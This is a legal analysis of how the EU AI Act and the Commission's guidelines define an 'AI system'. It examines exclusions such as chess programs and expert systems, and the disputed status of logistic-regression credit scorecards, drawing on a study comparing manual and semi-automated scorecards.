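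The test also requires someone to choose a measure of performance and a dataset, and the result can change with conditions. It makes more sense to limit the exclusion to systems that actually use a basic rule, as all the Commission's examples do. Even then, as Data Protection Report observes, the Commission draws no clear line between basic and advanced methods.

### Three pairs that seem to conflict

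Paragraph 48 puts the chess program outside the definition, yet paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and minimax is a search method. The best reading is that paragraph 39 describes tools a system can use to reason from encoded knowledge, and that using one of them doesn't by itself make the system AI. This must be true of sorting, which paragraph 39 also lists, because otherwise every database would be AI.

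The exclusion is less convincing for chess. The program contains the rules of the game and a representation of the board, and it works out moves that no programmer wrote down. This looks much like inference from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved", which recital 12 treats as an AI technique. Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may be separating basic rules from complex ones, but also describes the chess computer behind the example as ground-breaking and highly complex. It traces the problem to recital 12's conflicting treatment of human-written rules. The developer of a staff-scheduling program that relies on search would be unwise to treat the chess example as proof that the program is outside the Act.

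The Commission counts medical expert systems as AI in paragraph 39 but excludes "certain" of them in paragraph 55. The two paragraphs can be reconciled in a similar way. The excluded systems may be products that look up a fixed answer, while the others combine separate rules, as in the meningitis example. A regulator would then examine the program's architecture and ignore whether it is called an expert system.

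The Commission's comparison of non-AI systems with self-driving cars in paragraph 55 is less helpful. The Commission writes that non-AI systems can't handle such complexity, but an early diagnostic system couldn't handle a busy road either, so this comparison would exclude the Commission's own example of an AI system in paragraph 39. The classification can have serious consequences for medical device manufacturers, because AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment.

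Both systems in the last pair use machine learning to make predictions. The satellite system predicts network traffic and falls outside the definition under paragraph 44. The system in paragraph 55 predicts energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumer behaviour, and the Commission calls it AI. Performance could explain the different treatment, since the Commission describes the satellite system as performing about as well as established methods, whereas the energy system finds complex correlations that make its predictions more accurate. The systems' purposes could also explain it, since the satellite prediction helps to run a network efficiently and the energy prediction is the product itself.

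Both explanations have problems. Under the performance test, the satellite company's system would become AI if its model improved enough to clearly beat the older methods, even though the technique had not changed. The purpose test is hard to apply to an energy company that uses its forecasts to decide how much power to send where. Both systems learn a model from data, so the more natural reading of recital 12 is that both are AI. The guidelines support treating a system like the satellite company's as outside the definition, but a regulator is likely to question the example.

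### The defence of judging each case

The Commission guards against such conflicts by warning that each system must be judged on its own characteristics (paragraph 6) and that no automatic determination or exhaustive list is possible (paragraph 62). Recital 12 supports this caution because it calls for a definition flexible enough to accommodate rapid technological change.

Judging each case separately is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted a list of product names. It explains how two medical expert systems can be classified differently, and Linklaters agrees that no clear line can be drawn between an old arcade game such as Frogger and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures. But case-by-case judgments require a consistent standard, and the Commission supplies several standards that can lead to opposite results. Under Recital 12, the definition should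 also be clear and provide legal certainty. Linklaters suggests that the Commission could have adopted a presumption that, for the time being, only certain technologies such as machine learning are AI. That would have given companies a starting point without settling the classification of every product.

The Commission's wording is also inconsistent. Under paragraph 41, systems in the four categories "may" fall outside the definition, but paragraph 49 excludes "all" systems that meet its performance test. This exclusion is close to the automatic determination that paragraph 62 rules out.

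The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) leave the exclusions unchanged. They repeat that the Act does not cover every software application or automated decision-making system, and refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for more information.

MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) reports that a Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that automatically simulates a road accident from data entered by an expert. If the software only applies equations from physics to the expert's figures, the guidelines point towards excluding it. If it learned from earlier accidents how to fill in missing facts, the case for calling it AI is much stronger. Another question in the case, reproduced by EU Law Radar, concerns the right to an explanation of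 results produced by "AI or an algorithm for automated outcome generation". The distinction between AI and other algorithms matters here because the Act's right to an explanation applies only to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems.

### How a product can cross the line

An update can change how software is classified. The Commission notes that the sales dashboard in its example does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote. If the developer added such recommendations, the dashboard would no longer solely describe data, and paragraph 47 would no longer exclude it. That alone would not make it an AI system, because under paragraph 57 non-AI systems can also make recommendations.

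Whether a dashboard that makes recommendations is an AI system depends on how it produces them, though the messages on the screen may look similar either way. Suppose a manager writes a rule that suggests a discount whenever a product's sales fall by 10%. People alone have defined that rule, so recital 12 still excludes the system. If the developer instead trains a model on past promotions to predict which discount will raise sales most, the dashboard is very probably an AI system because its method comes from data.

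A spreadsheet stays outside the definition only while it has no "AI enabled functionalities", so a new forecasting feature could bring it in. The chess program could change less visibly if its developers fitted the value of each piece to a database of games instead of setting it by hand. The program would search as before, but its evaluation formula would now come from data.

Combining techniques can also bring a system within the definition. Data Protection Report questions whether a system that combines mathematical optimisation with other methods could count as simple, such as an image classifier that also uses reinforcement learning. Poretschkin similarly classifies a whole system by its component with the highest level of inference, so a company couldn't exclude a product by pointing to its simplest part.

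For companies with hundreds of programs, Data Protection Report recommends setting aside traditional software that has no AI add-ons and plays no part in automated decisions, such as a word processor. For the rest, it advises checking first whether the Act bans or regulates the use, and only then whether the tool might fall outside the definition. This order saves work because most programs have no regulated use, so their classification will rarely matter. It also means a company should check again when a program gets a new function or use.

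## Logistic regression, credit scoring and the charge of vagueness

A lender that scores loan applicants has to decide whether its software is an AI system, because point 5(b) of Annex III to the Act classifies such a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Many lenders calculate these scores with logistic regression, which the Commission names among the exclusions from the definition in paragraph 42 of the guidelines. If paragraph 42 excludes the method itself, much of Europe's credit scoring falls outside the Act.

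In the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), lenders wrote that credit scores come mostly from traditional statistical techniques, including logistic regression and decision trees. The signatories included ACCIS, the association of credit bureaus, according to the Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring*. They were lobbying for an exemption, but Poretschkin also describes such scorecards as widely used in retail lending.

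A logistic regression model multiplies each fact about an applicant, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, by a weight and adds a constant *b*, which gives a total *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*. It then converts *z* into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). People choose the form of this equation, and a computer searches for the weights and constant that best fit the defaults in past lending records. The dispute is over whether that search counts as inferring how to generate an output.

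### Two readings of paragraph 42

The Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate "traditional, well established optimization methods, such as linear or logistic regression". This wording could place regression models themselves outside the definition, or only tools that speed up regression.

The grammar favours the narrow reading, because the passage gives regression as an example of what the excluded systems accelerate. Reed Smith restates the passage this way. ICCL concludes that logistic regression falls within the Act. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes optimising how a system functions from adjusting its decision-making model. In a program that decides who receives a benefit or a loan, the regression is the decision-making model.

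But under the narrow reading, the mention of regression applies to almost no systems. An ordinary computer can fit a logistic regression to a large set of loan records in seconds, so few companies need a tool that approximates one. Poretschkin likewise finds that improving or accelerating optimisation methods generally plays no role in regression models.

The background also favours the broad reading. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024) reproduces the Commission's question to respondents, in which the Commission wrote that statistical methods such as logistic regression had "triggered questions" about the Act's scope and promised a method for telling AI from simpler software. A passage covering only tools for speeding up regression would not fit that question well.

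A disagreement inside the Commission may explain the ambiguous wording. The day before the guidelines were published, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that departments were arguing over whether the Act should cover logistic regression, and that the argument had delayed the guidelines. The ambiguity may have been a compromise, though this is a guess.

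Both readings conflict with recital 12, because the Commission accepts that the excluded systems can infer but still treats them as basic data processing. On the narrow reading, the conflict affects a few optimisation tools. On the broad reading, the Commission concedes that regression meets the key condition in Article 3(1) but excludes it anyway. A bank that relied on paragraph 42 in court would be citing non-binding guidance against the text of the law.

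A better argument for the bank is that regression does not infer at all, because people choose the equation and the data only determine its weights. The opposing argument is that a model whose weights come from data is derived from data, which is how recital 12 describes inference. The opposing argument fits the recital's wording better, because the recital does not require data to determine a model's structure as well as its weights.

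### Two scorecards with almost the same accuracy

Poretschkin's scale from level 0 to level 4 makes the disagreement more precise.

| Level | What the data determine | Examples | Status under the Act, according to Poretschkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the method | Hand-written rules, averages | Not AI |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed equation | Plain linear or logistic regression | Unclear |
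| 2 | Which of several predefined structures to use | Regression with automatic selection of variables | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure itself | Decision trees (3a), nearest-neighbour methods (3b) | Able to infer |
| 4 | How the system represents its inputs | Deep neural networks | Able to infer |

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, the threshold for AI lies somewhere above level 1. Otherwise, fitting a few weights may be enough for a system to count as AI.

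To see how this would work in practice, Poretschkin built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The dataset records ten facts about each borrower and whether they fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. Poretschkin left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, used 70% of the records to build the scorecards and kept the rest for testing.

Both scorecards divide each fact into bands before applying logistic regression. Each band receives a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio of its share of all reliable borrowers to its share of all defaulters. In one trial division of monthly income, the lowest band contained about 13.1% of the reliable borrowers and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its value was ln(13.1/17.6), or about −0.30. The regression uses these values instead of the raw figures to assign a weight to each fact, and a final step converts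 the results into points.

On the manual scorecard, an applicant with no recent payments 30 to 59 days late gains 8 points, and an applicant with two or more loses 29. Every additional 20 points doubles the odds of avoiding default. If everything else is equal, the first applicant's odds are therefore about 3.6 times the second's, because their scores differ by 37 points.

The scorecards differ in how Poretschkin chose the bands and the facts to include. For the semi-automated one, a decision tree found the cut-off points that best separated defaulters from other borrowers, within limits set by people, such as a minimum of 5% of borrowers in each band. An algorithm then added facts one at a time, as long as each improved the model enough. The use of the tree puts that scorecard at level 3a. For the manual scorecard, people made both choices with the help of statistical tables, so the regression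 alone determines its level, which is 1.

The study measured accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For any cut-off score, a bank can calculate the share of defaulters and the share of reliable borrowers it would reject. Plotting the first share against the second for every cut-off gives the curve. The area under it equals the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen reliable borrower. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

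The semi-automated scorecard reached 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. In 10,000 such pairs, the first would rank about 15 more correctly. The gap was wider on average precision (0.3737 against 0.3602), which is more informative when defaults are rare. The scorecards treated some facts nearly identically. For example, both divided payments 30 to 59 days late into the same three bands, with points that differed by at most one.

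On the broad reading of paragraph 42, the manual scorecard could fall outside the Act while the semi-automated one would be a high-risk AI system. A rejected applicant could not tell which of them the bank had used. The bank could also switch categories with little effort. Merging two similar bands by hand would not change the level, in Poretschkin's analysis, but replacing the tree's cut-off points with human ones would remove the tree's contribution. If staff also chose the facts, only the regression's contribution would remain.

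Poretschkin places the hand-drawn bands at level 0, but they depend on data more than that level suggests. The people drawing them repeatedly adjusted them to raise a statistic calculated from past defaults. The tree did the same automatically and more thoroughly.

The legislators chose to define AI by how it works, so the two scorecards could deserve different legal treatment despite their similar accuracy. But the duties at stake include controls on data quality, and both scorecards take their weights from the same lending records. If those records reflect past discrimination, having a person choose the income bands will not remove it.

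The accuracy result comes from one public dataset with fewer variables than lenders typically have. With hundreds of candidate variables, automation might improve accuracy more, and a bank would then give up more accuracy by staying at level 1.

### What banks and insurers argue

Poretschkin cites ACCIS's reply to the 2024 consultation as an example of the industry's repeated doubts that logistic regression is AI. AFME, a trade association for banks in Europe's financial markets, raised the same doubts in 2026, arguing that static logistic regression models are deterministic, do not adapt, rely on manually selected variables, are easy to explain and remain under full human control.

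Only the point about manually selected variables helps much with the definition, because it concerns where the model's method comes from. It would keep the manual scorecard outside the definition, but not one with automatic selection. Article 3(1) does not mention explainability, and it makes adaptiveness optional. A lack of adaptiveness also does not distinguish regression from banks' other models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), an article in the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, reports on workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. None of the 13 allows a model to keep learning after deployment, and their credit scoring models are mainly based on decision trees.

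AFME also cites a European Central Bank opinion that highly explainable models should not face the high-risk rules solely because of what they are used for. This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, since a lender can check a short scorecard line by line, but it does not show that such a scorecard falls outside the current definition of an AI system.

In a note to a chart of the banks' methods, Singh and colleagues write that there is "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. The note dates from November 2025, nine months after the Commission published its answer. As they warn, the 13 banks are too few to represent the sector, but the note is good evidence that paragraph 42 had not settled the question for specialists in banking supervision.

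Insurers have a similar problem with generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The Actuarial Association of Europe told the Commission that these models, a primary tool for setting premiums, have fixed parameters once calibrated and must be recalibrated manually. It asked the Commission to exclude them, along with mortality tables and the formulas insurers use to estimate future claims. The guidelines do not mention generalised linear models by name. But if paragraph 42 excludes logistic regression, it would be hard to explain why other models in the same family count as AI.

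According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights organisation CDT Europe, by contrast, opposes exempting systems based on linear and logistic regression from Annex III. It argues that these systems can seriously affect people's rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions.

### Does the vagueness matter?

Critics had expected the guidelines to reduce this kind of uncertainty. The day after publication, ICCL wrote that the guidelines added to the confusion, and urged regulators to use "sound reasoning" in interpreting the definition. Reed Smith accepts that judging each system separately keeps the definition adaptable, but says this makes legal assessment harder for organisations. Linklaters asks how large the grey area is and how well it matches the harms the law is meant to address.

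Linklaters also gives the best reply to its own criticism. It argues that the Act's main duties apply to a few narrow categories of use, and that the technology needed for those uses will often clearly be AI. For other uses, it calls the question of whether a system counts as AI "largely academic". Paragraph 63 of the guidelines supports this reply, since the Commission says there that most AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

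For much of finance, the reply works. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, the European Commission lists many uses that are not high-risk under point 5(b) even if the software is AI:

- assessing companies, as long as the system is not also intended to assess individuals;
- detecting financial fraud, if that is the system's main purpose;
- setting the price of a loan, if a separate system assesses creditworthiness;
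- deciding on credit that is not an essential service, such as a travel loan.

The same is true of motor and home insurance, because point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance. An insurer that prices car policies with a generalised linear model can decide whether the model is high-risk without first settling whether it is AI. But if the insurer uses the same kind of model to price individual health policies, whether the high-risk rules apply depends on whether the model is AI.

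The reply fails for consumer loans and mortgages. Linklaters assumes that regulated uses need sophisticated technology, but a lender can score applicants with a short table of points. Point 5(b) also covers a credit agency's system even when another company makes the decision, and a single scorecard can affect a person's access to loans, housing, healthcare and telephone services.

Data protection law also protects credit applicants. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* cites the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a credit agency that supplied lenders with a probability value. The Court held that calculating this value automatically was an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relied heavily on it. This protection reduces the harm of a gap in the AI Act, but it does not replace the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

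### What could settle the line

Only the Court of Justice can give a final answer on what counts as an AI system, and neither of the first two cases on the Act raises that question. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote that both cases were before the Court in May 2026 and concerned the right to an explanation in Article 86.

In case C-806/24, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argues that the automatic calculation of the fees falls under Article 86. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, groups the Bulgarian court's 17 questions under the right to an explanation, the fairness of a compensation fee and legal costs. Even if the Court examined what counts as AI, its answer on billing software that applies a fixed tariff would concern the exclusion of human-written rules and reveal little about regression.

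Case C-245/25, a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers involving accident-simulation software, comes closer to testing the definition of an AI system, but none of its ten questions cites Article 3(1). EU Law Radar lists the case as pending. The first question is whether such software is a high-risk AI system. The Court could answer no without defining AI, because the relevant point of Annex III concerns systems used by or for judicial authorities. It might also decline to interpret provisions that did not yet apply, an issue the Bulgarian court itself raises.

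The European Parliament and Council could have settled the matter in the Digital Omnibus, but they did not change Article 3(1). They did rewrite the definition of "safety component" in the same article because they thought it was not clear enough.

The Commission could act fastest by rewriting paragraph 42. Its 2026 draft on high-risk systems does not do this. The chapter on credit scoring and insurance never mentions regression and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines. One of its examples of a high-risk system reviews life insurance applications using mortality tables, which the actuaries wanted excluded. But the example assumes that the system is AI, so it does not show that a mortality table alone would be AI. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for adopting the final version.

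The Commission could improve the guidelines by stating whether a model counts as an AI system when data determine only its weights, and whether selecting the variables automatically changes the answer. It would still have to reconcile any exemption with recital 12.

### Scorecards already in use

Many lenders can postpone the question because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus changed it to the date on which the corresponding high-risk rules apply, according to Cuatrecasas. For credit scoring, that date is 2 December 2027. The Parliament and Council also clarified that if one unit is lawfully on the market by the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too.

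A bank that introduces a regression scorecard before December 2027 can keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if a court later decides that it is an AI system. This gives lenders a reason to launch models before that date and to avoid redesigning them afterwards.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders update scorecards as borrowers' behaviour changes, and recalculating the weights on new data is a smaller step than redrawing the bands or adding variables. In its 2026 draft, the Commission refers banks to the definition of a "material change" in the rules for internal models used to calculate capital requirements. A bank that replaced hand-drawn bands with a decision tree would have a weak claim to the exemption, and would also move its scorecard from level 1 to level 3a on Poretschkin's scale.
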